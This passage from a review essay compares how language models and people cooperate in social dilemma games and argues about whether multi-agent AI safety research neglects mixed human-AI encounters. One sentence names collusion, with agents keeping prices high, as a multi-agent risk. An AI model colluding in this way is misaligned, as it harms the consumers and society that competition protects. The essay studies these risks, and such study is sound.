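Whether findings carry over to people depends on the model, the game and what the researchers measure. Teo lists an early study in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) also found GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 more cooperative than people, and especially forgiving towards opponents who defected less than 30% of the time. But Llama 3 exploited its opponent unless the opponent always cooperated. Among the 25 models that Affonso tested, Anthropic's cooperated 69–72% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Google's 8–57%. Models vary so widely that a researcher can find one that matches the human average in almost any game.

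A more demanding test is whether a model's cooperation varies across games as people's does. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation*, ran three small models on 121 games that more than 500 people had played at a festival in Barcelona in 2014. The games differed only in what a lone cooperator and a lone defector earned. Llama 3.1 8B's cooperation rates had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, compared with 0.78 for the Nash equilibrium. Qwen 2.5 7B's rates correlated more strongly with the equilibrium (0.93) than with people's rates (0.79).

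Llama's result is impressive for such a small model, but the errors in individual games were still large. The mean squared difference between Llama's cooperation rates and people's was 0.031, which means a typical gap of

√0.031 ≈ 0.18,

or 18 percentage points. The match also took a lot of work on the prompt. When the researchers asked Llama for a one-letter answer, its choices looked almost random. The human pattern appeared after they made it compare the payoffs step by step and used Qwen to filter out illogical answers. They selected prompts that produced the most cooperation in games where cooperating is the only sensible choice. People cooperate a lot in those games too, so the selection probably helped to produce the resemblance. Cera Palatsi and colleagues have preregistered predictions for 320 further games, and an experiment with people on those games would be a much better test.

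#### How people and models respond to a change in the game

People cooperate much more in some situations than in others, and many models do not adjust in the same way. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* uses human data in which people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing. Of the five small models in the comparison, Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more than people did in this comparison, although it had cooperated slightly less than people did in Cera Palatsi and colleagues' games.

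These figures are weak evidence. Each model played one 100-round trial per condition, and the researchers ran no significance tests. In the condition with changing partners, a model with memory played one without memory, unlike the human participants. Larger and newer models may also respond differently, since those in *CoopEval* did much worse when their partners changed. People's results moved in the same direction, although *CoopEval*'s players could see a new partner's history.

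*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, also by Teo, examines how play develops over time. The study used versions of Qwen 2.5 from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in 360 combinations of size, prompt and other settings. It compared the models' contributions to a public goods game with those of 96 people in each round, using the whole spread of choices and not only the average. One of its two measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance,

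D = max over x of |F_model(x) − F_human(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of players who contribute x or less. Two groups can have the same average and still be far apart on this measure, for example if half the people give everything and half give nothing while every model gives half.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, reproduced some of the variation in people's contributions, but no setting reproduced their decline over time. People started near half their endowment and gave less as the game went on, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts for players who value future payoffs, but they didn't defect in the final round when the prompt announced it. Teo concludes that the models respond to the general type of game and don't work out what to do in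 each round. This may be particular to Qwen 2.5, because some models in Affonso's benchmark cooperated until the end and then defected.

According to *Playing Against the Machine*, the chance of another round is the strongest influence on people's cooperation in repeated games, but GPT-4 does not respond to it. *CoopEval* reports that newer models did not respond to it either when it ranged from 70% to 90%. Similarly, human groups in the collective-risk game reach the target mostly when the risk is high, while most of Huynh and colleagues' models paid whatever the risk. A researcher who studied only models could therefore wrongly conclude that neither the chance of another round nor the level of risk matters much to people.

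#### Models that play better than people

Models can also differ from people by playing better. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used records of 411 people who had played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs. Each program followed a pattern that an attentive player could exploit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B each played 20 games against each of the same programs.

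The strongest models won more often than people, and against more complicated opponents. To find out why, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short computer programs to improve their score. They scored each program on how well it predicted a player's next move and how easy it was to understand. The best programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro both learned from rewards and tracked the opponent, but Gemini's tracked the opponent in more detail and also accounted for what other moves would have earned. The researchers warn that a program can predict a player's choices well without showing how the player makes them.

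The rock-paper-scissors result suggests that a strong model may find patterns in a person's play that another person would miss. It can't show whether models cooperate like people, because the game has no cooperative option. Models may be worse at coping with change, which the game didn't test because the programs kept to the same rules throughout. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma noticed a change in the opponent's strategy within a few rounds but adapted less well than people.

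Some researchers now avoid claiming that models are like people. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that a partner's reputation, strategy and displayed emotions all affect how much models cooperate, which fits decades of research on people. But the researchers treat the human findings as a point of reference and say they do not aim to show that models cooperate the way humans do.

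### Do models treat people as they treat other models?

Many models play differently when the prompt says that their opponents are people. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models to guess two-thirds of the average guess, the same kind of game that Barak and Costa-Gomes used with students. Each model answered three prompts 50 times each. The prompts differed only in whether they described the opponents as humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you".

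Of the 28 models, 21 guessed clearly lower against other AIs than against humans. As a group, their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs, but only 12 of the 21 typically guessed 0 against AIs. A guess of 0 is the best choice only if everyone else reasons all the way to the equilibrium, so these 12 evidently answered as if AIs would reason that far and people would not. Barak and Costa-Gomes's students made a similar distinction, but their average gap was only six points.

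The 20-point gap is a median for models that Kim selected partly because they guessed lower against AIs, so it overstates the gap across all 28 models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the seven excluded models, also guessed lower against other AIs (10) than against humans (16). Kim excluded it because it guessed slightly higher against models like itself (10.5) than against other AIs. GPT-3.5, also excluded, guessed 50 against every opponent.

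Kim interprets the results as evidence of self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models' training text describes computers as more logical than people. The average difference between AIs in general and "AI models like you", which matters most for self-awareness, was only about one point.

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 language-model agents into two arbitrary groups and had each agent share points between two others by choosing one of 13 options. The middle options were neutral, and those towards either end gave more to one recipient at the other's expense. When only one recipient belonged to the agent's own group, agents significantly favoured that recipient in all three versions of the task. When the researchers told the agents that the other group consisted entirely of humans, their choices moved back to the middle and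 the favouritism was no longer significant.

An experiment using only models would therefore have predicted a bias against people, but the bias did not appear when the model believed its partners were human. The researchers argue that models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly and apply it only when they recognise a human. In their later tests, agents that were unsure whether the other side was human could show the bias again. This matters for online games in which the model is told nothing about its partner.

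Neither experiment is a social dilemma, so the results don't show whether models cooperate more or less with people. A belief that people reason less deeply need not change a selfish player's choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is best however well the partner reasons, but it could matter a great deal in the Stag Hunt, where the best choice depends on what the partner will do. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) varied the partner's identity in a repeated public goods game, but only between "another AI agent" and the model itself. Adding a human partner as a third description would be an easy way to measure a model's counterpart to the machine penalty. Even then, the "person" would exist only in the prompt, and the way real people write or play may matter more than the label.

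### Do the same mechanisms work in mixed groups?

A model and a person can fail together at a task that pairs of models and pairs of people both do well. The clearest evidence comes from *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), which gave the same communication task to pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and mixed pairs. Partners had to refer to 18 tangrams, human-like figures assembled from simple shapes. Of 168 people recruited, 109 finished. Pairs of people and pairs of GPT-5 copies formed conventions, but mixed pairs did not. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI, so being told can't explain the result, though some participants may have guessed.

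This was a common-interest task, so no player had a reason not to cooperate. The problem appeared only when people were paired with GPT-5. A study that tested people and GPT-5 separately would have found conventions in both groups and suggested that the two would cooperate well.

#### Talking and repetition

For cheap talk, the direction of the effect does carry over. Messages raised cooperation among Lorè and colleagues' models, as one chat per game did between people and GPT-5.2. The reasons may be quite different, though. A player who chooses at random, cooperating with probability p, switches between rounds with probability

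2p(1 − p),

which is never more than 50%. Without messages, two of the four models switched over 90% of the time, so they must have been alternating almost mechanically. They did so even in a game where cooperating is always the better choice. Both players alternated throughout in 591 of 600 pairs of Qwen models, and most of these pairs moved back and forth together between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

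Messages helped these models largely by correcting a strange switching habit that people are unlikely to share. Switching fell by 83 and 74 points in the two models with this habit, but by only 15 and 8 points in the others. People who chat with GPT-5.2 probably gain something else, such as confidence that it will cooperate. So good results in both settings don't show that messages work the same way in each.

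Repeating a game is only partly effective at producing cooperation, both between models and between people and models. *CoopEval* and *Playing Against the Machine* both used GPT-5.2 and gave each game an 80% chance of continuing after every round. When GPT-5.2 played other models, its payoff averaged 0.59 on *CoopEval*'s scale across four games. People playing GPT-5.2 without chat cooperated in about half of all rounds. These figures are not directly comparable because one measures payoffs and the other measures choices.

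#### Contracts, mediators and reputation

The games between people and models in *Playing Against the Machine* and in Akata and colleagues' study rely on repetition, and the former also allows chat, but neither adds contracts, mediators or a reputation system. The nearest evidence on such mechanisms comes from Makovi and colleagues' experiment, where the power to reward and punish closed the gap in cooperation between partners assumed to be people and partners assumed to be machines, though all the players were human. People's behaviour in related situations gives some idea of where *CoopEval*'s ranking might change with human players.

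Contracts should carry over best in one respect, because they change the payoffs and so depend less on trust. But people have to accept the contract first. *CoopEval* used GPT-5.2 to search the models' written reasoning for 15 kinds of justification, and a dislike of unequal outcomes almost never appeared. People often care about inequality. In Fu and colleagues' bargaining game, they refused about 15% of unfair opening offers from other people, even though refusing usually left them with less. Models might therefore readily accept a contract that leaves both sides better off but gives one of them most of the gain, while people might reject it.

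A mediator is useful only if players delegate their decisions to it. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, people let ChatGPT make about 40% of their decisions. They might delegate more often to a mediator with a simple public plan, because they could check what it would do. Weaker models such as GPT-4o and the small Qwen model also often failed to delegate, even when it was in their interest, and GPT-4o scored only 0.24 under mediation.

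Experiments with only models may underestimate how well reputation works with people. *CoopEval* contrasts its models' poor results with a 2001 experiment in which people tended to give more under indirect reciprocity, where help goes to or comes from a third party, than when they repaid the person who had helped them. That experiment studied people who received help and then helped someone else, which is not quite the same as judging a partner by past behaviour. Still, a designer who dropped reputation systems because models use them badly might lose something that works with people.

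The near-perfect scores after selection are the least likely to carry over to people. They depend on replacing models that earn little with models that earn more, which a company can do with its negotiating model but not with its customers. People may learn to play better, but learning is a different process and may not produce the same result. Even among models, selection doesn't always favour cooperation. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game, the player who contributes least in a group always earns the most in that group, and selection within one group of six favoured the model that contributed least.

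In the same game, six players who each pay 20 units reach the target of 120 with nothing to spare. In groups of different models, a single player that stopped paying in the last round often made the whole group fail. People tend to contribute less towards the end of public goods games, so a group of models that always succeeds by itself could start failing when one person joins.

### How old the models are

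Mixed games take longer to run than model-only games, because researchers have to recruit and pay people. By the time the results appear, the model is often out of date:

| Experiment with people | Model they faced | Results | Newer OpenAI model already available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' games with chat | GPT-4 | 2024 | GPT-4o |
| Dvorak and colleagues | ChatGPT, January 2023 version | 2025 | GPT-4o |
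| Barak and Costa-Gomes | GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 | 2025 | GPT-4o |
| Akata and colleagues | GPT-4 | 2025 | GPT-4o |
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 2025 | GPT-4o |
| *Playing Against the Machine*, October version | GPT-5.2 | 2026 | GPT-5.6 |

Studies with people do not always lag behind model-only ones. Fu and colleagues had people bargain with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, a month before Affonso's benchmark appeared with the same model in it. Model-only studies can also use old models, or small ones because these are cheap and open to inspection. Lorè and colleagues, for example, used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

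Age matters because newer models often cooperate less. Without any mechanism, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of *CoopEval*'s games, while the newer models nearly always defected. All were told to maximise their own points, so that instruction alone can't explain the difference. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found a similar contrast between GPT-4o and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. All-GPT-4o groups cooperated at a very high level, and cooperation fell steadily as o1 replaced more of their members. In mixed groups, o1 took advantage of GPT-4o's contributions and earned more.

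Anthropic's models cooperated at high rates in Affonso's benchmark, so newer models are not selfish in every setting. Instructions also affect behavior. Most of the models Huynh and colleagues tested paid less at zero risk when told that only their own final payoff mattered.

Newer models could reverse some conclusions about people. Caution was misplaced towards the ChatGPT in Dvorak and colleagues' study, which always cooperated, but it would be reasonable towards a current model told to earn as much as it can. Similarly, some of Barak and Costa-Gomes's students wrongly expected GPT-3.5 to reason its way to a guess of zero. Kim's results suggest that they would have been much closer with GPT-5, which typically guessed 0 against other AIs and about 20 against people.

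## Is the emphasis on games between models a mistake?

The emphasis on games between models is easier to defend as a correction to AI safety research, which has mostly studied one model at a time, than as a way to learn how people will get on with AI agents. There are good reasons to study how agents with different owners interact, but they don't apply to people dealing with somebody else's agent, which is already happening.

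Defenders of the emphasis compare games between models with AI safety research as a whole, where such games are scarce, while critics compare them with games that include people, which are scarcer still. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announces funding for multi-agent research after a decade in which the company concentrated on individual models. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, complain that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact.

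### Why study agents together?

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, the agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. In conflict, their goals partly differ, and they reach an outcome even though another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In collusion, they cooperate where society wants them to compete, as when sellers' pricing programs keep prices high.

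One of their experiments shows how testing models separately can miss such a failure. They trained one version of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model was following the rules it had learned, so testing it alone would have revealed nothing wrong. But the researchers built the disagreement in, so the result doesn't show how often real systems would conflict.

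The argument from incentives is stronger. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent can each do exactly what their owners want and still fail to agree on a price that would suit both, because the owners want different things. Hammond and colleagues therefore treat aligning each agent with its owner as a separate subject. They expect miscoordination to decline as models get better at communicating, whereas conflict and collusion could get worse.

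That forecast supports giving priority to mixed-motive games, but it is about agents dealing with other agents. In the tangram task, GPT-5 coordinated with copies of itself but not with people, even though both partners had the same goal. One experiment can't show that this difficulty will last.

One objection is that agents with different owners rarely meet yet. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* acknowledges that most multi-agent systems today have a single owner, and that more mixed systems are only beginning to emerge. But the funders of the 2026 call argue against waiting, because the protocols agents use to communicate are spreading quickly and will be hard to replace once many companies depend on them.

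The funders name three papers as the inspiration for the call. These papers come from Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which are all partners in the call, so the funders' agreement is not independent evidence that the risks are large.

Past failures are better evidence, but some of them involved people too. Hammond and colleagues' case studies include the flash crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices that is a standard example of machines failing together. People were trading in that market as well, and *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) classes such markets as systems of people and machines. It reports that high-speed trading programs made the crash worse but did not cause it.

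Not everyone treats the case of one model and one user as separate from multi-agent problems. In *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, Jaques argues that safety training treats the user as a fixed part of the environment, even though users adapt to the model. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that a person and an assistant are technically two agents, but it generally turns down work on aligning one with the other. A defender of this policy could say that an assistant and its user are at least supposed to have the same goal.

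That defence does not apply to a shop employee who gets a call from a customer's agent. The agent is not meant to share the employee's goals, so aligning it with the customer may not help the employee. Research on interacting agents can also easily leave the employee out, because the employee is not an AI system.

### What the funding rules leave room for

Under the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 rules, a game between one person and one model usually qualifies only if the model acts for someone else. The table applies the rules to designs from earlier experiments and projects. The last column is an inference from the published wording, not a record of the Foundation's decisions.

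| Design | Example | Position under the 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| One person bargains with a model that has no beneficiary | Fu and colleagues, second condition | Outside the usual definition |
| One person bargains with a model that has a human beneficiary | Fu and colleagues, third condition | Eligible |
| Several people share a pot with one AI member | Mutzner and colleagues | Eligible |
| Several people's agents bargain with each other | Vaccaro and colleagues | Eligible |
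| One person and a model share a score | Liu and colleagues | Outside the usual definition, and low priority |
| A model helps one person with their own work | Shao and colleagues | Probably excluded |
| AI helps people negotiate with each other | Doshi-Velez's project | Eligible if the stakes are high |

Fu and colleagues' experiment shows that the definition can be hard to apply. To measure the effect of a beneficiary, they had to include a condition without one, and that condition on its own would not fit the definition. But the Foundation says only what multi-agent problems "typically" include, so a reviewer could accept the whole experiment. The Foundation had already funded Jaques and Levine's benchmark of how models negotiate with people before these rules.

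The Cooperative AI Foundation's guidance in *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* is more explicit. It says the Foundation does not expect to fund work on cooperation "between individual humans and AI systems". It invites proposals for tools that help groups with conflicting interests cooperate, for example over climate change or armed conflict. The tools must address those conflicting interests directly, so a chatbot that only summarised each side's documents would not qualify.

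That restriction applies to one research area. The Foundation's top two priorities for 2025 were to understand and evaluate how able and how inclined AI systems are to cooperate. A mixed game could fit these priorities if the researchers presented it as a test of the model, although people's reactions might then get less attention.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 funding call has less room for research involving people. It excludes AI that helps people cooperate, as well as methods for making individual agents more cooperative if researchers test those agents only alone or in pairs. The call's budget is about three times the total of the Foundation's first 12 listed grants, and a single project can receive up to $1 million.

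The funders also exclude "toy systems", such as simple repeated games, unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to populations of agents with tools and lasting memory. This rule would probably exclude *CoopEval*'s Prisoner's Dilemma and most of the games that people have played with models. The funders cite Akata and colleagues' repeated games as important progress with important limitations. Their case for multi-agent research therefore doesn't support the kind of model-only games that researchers have mostly run so far.

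The funders want realistic simulations, and they want researchers to establish when the results apply to real deployments. If a simulation represents a marketplace with human customers, that is hard to establish without observing human customers. An applicant could therefore justify an experiment with people as a check on a simulation, although the call does not ask for one.

The funders are selective because they think philanthropy should pay for research that markets would not otherwise support. Companies have a commercial reason to study how customers respond to their agents, but less reason to study the people those agents contact, who may pay them nothing, or to publish what they learn.

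Funding rules probably explain little of the existing imbalance. Projects under the 2025 rules can last two years, so few of their results could have appeared in time for Jia and Zhao's count, which ended in September 2025. The rules are more likely to affect future research, and other funders have different rules. The Foresight Institute, for example, invites proposals on interactions among people, machines or both, and mentions benefits for one-to-one interactions.

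### People who did not choose the agent

Consumer agents already deal with people other than their users. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a personal agent that can negotiate for its user, for example to get more for a used car or lower a bill. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Muse can also phone businesses for paying subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes agents that can start a refund request once the user approves, or help rearrange volunteers' shifts at an event.

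The user decides how much access the agent gets, and Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys anything. The car buyer, the volunteer and the employee who answers the phone made no such choice. Their interests can also conflict with the user's, since a better price for the seller is a worse one for the buyer. These are horizontal problems in the 2020 agenda's sense, and the agent is acting for a human.

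So far there are only anecdotes about how these people react. Willison (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that employees there really dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would happily do for the coworker. Similarly, Godazgar and colleagues found that players labelled as AI earned little more when the label might mean that they represented a person.

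A Meta researcher had a better experience. According to a post quoted in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026), Muse waited on hold, spoke to a customer service representative and resolved the problem. But Koebler also reports that Meta was testing a system in which call-centre staff made some of Muse's calls. Anyone who studied such calls would need to know whether a human or an AI was speaking, and which one the person on the other end thought it was.

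Defenders of the emphasis can reply that people who deal with AI agents will soon have agents of their own. Meta (2026) reports that more than a million businesses use AI chatbots to talk to customers on Messenger and WhatsApp every week, and describes interactions between agents as the logical end point. The 2020 agenda made a similar forecast.

A simple calculation shows how long mixed encounters could remain common. Suppose a proportion q of people and businesses use agents, and any two parties are equally likely to meet. The proportion of encounters between two agents is q², and the proportion between a person and an agent is 2q(1 − q). If 10% use agents, 1% of encounters are between agents and 18% are mixed. Encounters between agents become more common than mixed ones only when

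q² > 2q(1 − q), or q > 2/3.

Real encounters are not random. If almost every business had an agent, both customers' agents and customers without agents would usually deal with one. The frequency of encounters also doesn't determine how much harm they can do. Hammond and colleagues worry about errors that are tolerable in one system but compound across a network, and one such failure could do more harm than thousands of awkward phone calls between customers and agents.

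### Can researchers predict mixed groups from separate ones?

Tsvetkova and colleagues argue that studying people alone or machines alone isn't enough to deduce how a group containing both will behave. Machines act differently from people, and people treat them differently from other people. Merely suspecting that machines are present can also change how people behave.

In one cooperative game where players had to form groups, bots trained on human behaviour adapted slowly, and mixed groups did worse than groups of only people or only bots. In a different coordination game, bots that sometimes acted at random helped groups reach a solution sooner, so a bot that seems worse on its own can make a mixed group better. These bots reduced conflicts even between people, including when participants knew they were playing with bots.

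Tsvetkova and colleagues chose examples to illustrate their argument and did not search the literature systematically. Most of the machines in those examples were much simpler than today's language models. The tangram experiment used GPT-5 and supports the same conclusion, but it covered only one task.

The argument also counts against many mixed games. If researchers can't predict a group's behaviour from its members, a game between one person and one model can't show what will happen in a market with thousands of each. Experiments with people also can't replace experiments with machines alone. Tsvetkova and colleagues warn that driverless cars trained on human driving may cause traffic jams when they meet each other.

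They recommend experiments that compare groups of people, groups of machines and mixed groups, and that vary whether people know which players are machines. Games between models would remain useful as one condition. Hammond and colleagues similarly call for studies of how well simulations match real deployments, so the two teams disagree less about methods than their different subjects suggest.

### Norms that may settle early

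The funders want to test agents' protocols before companies become locked into them, and the same reasoning applies to people's habits. People haven't yet settled whether an agent should always announce itself, whether it is rude to hang up on one, or whether a seller may offer an agent a worse price than it would offer a person. If they settle these questions through experience with a few popular products, the answers may be hard to change.

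Online communities already have different rules for simpler bots. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, Wikipedia's bots are open-source and labeled, and their owners register them and get approval. Twitter has tried to remove covert bots, but these bots have spread misinformation and worsened political conflict.

The rules for bots explain only part of the difference. Reddit has no effective barrier to covert bots either, but Tsvetkova and colleagues find less misinformation and polarisation there than on Twitter, which they attribute to Reddit's separate, heavily moderated communities. A norm that works in one setting may therefore fail in another, which is a reason to study agents where people meet them.

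One could argue, though, that it is too early for such studies. Few people have received many calls from AI agents, so an experiment now might mostly measure surprise, which will wear off. Clifton raised a similar doubt in 2020 about how long behavioural evidence would stay relevant. But researchers who wait will have no record of how people behaved before they got used to agents, so they won't be able to tell which habits the agents changed.

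### Practical obstacles and separate literatures

Some of the imbalance has practical causes. Vaccaro and colleagues' MIT competition produced about 116 negotiations between agents for every one between a person and an agent. Experiments with people require recruitment and ethical approval, and approval is harder to obtain if researchers want to hide that a player is a machine. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest using covert bots in online communities only where such bots already exist, and warn that users may still object. Payments to participants need not be the main obstacle. At £5 each, paying as many people as Dvorak and colleagues studied would cost about £14,500, roughly a tenth of the Cooperative AI Foundation's median grant. The Foundation considers work less relevant if it depends heavily on features of current systems that are likely to change. Slow experiments often end up testing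 outdated models, so this puts them at a further disadvantage unless their findings are mainly about people.

Much of the research on mixed games also comes from economists and psychologists, who study their own questions about trust, fairness and bargaining. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often they cite the 2020 agenda, but their work looks only loosely connected to it. Tsvetkova and colleagues, whose backgrounds include sociology and economics, present their review as extending research on machine behaviour, hybrid collective intelligence and "Social AI", without naming cooperative AI. The suggested readings in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) include that review, a 1983 classic on human-computer interaction and a 2019 paper on machine behaviour.

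Both Hammond and colleagues and the funders of the 2026 call cite the 2020 agenda. But the earlier works that the funders say they build on are mostly theory and research agendas about artificial agents, and none is an experiment in which people play games with machines. A researcher who started from that list could easily miss Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, which tested how people respond when an AI system makes decisions for someone else.
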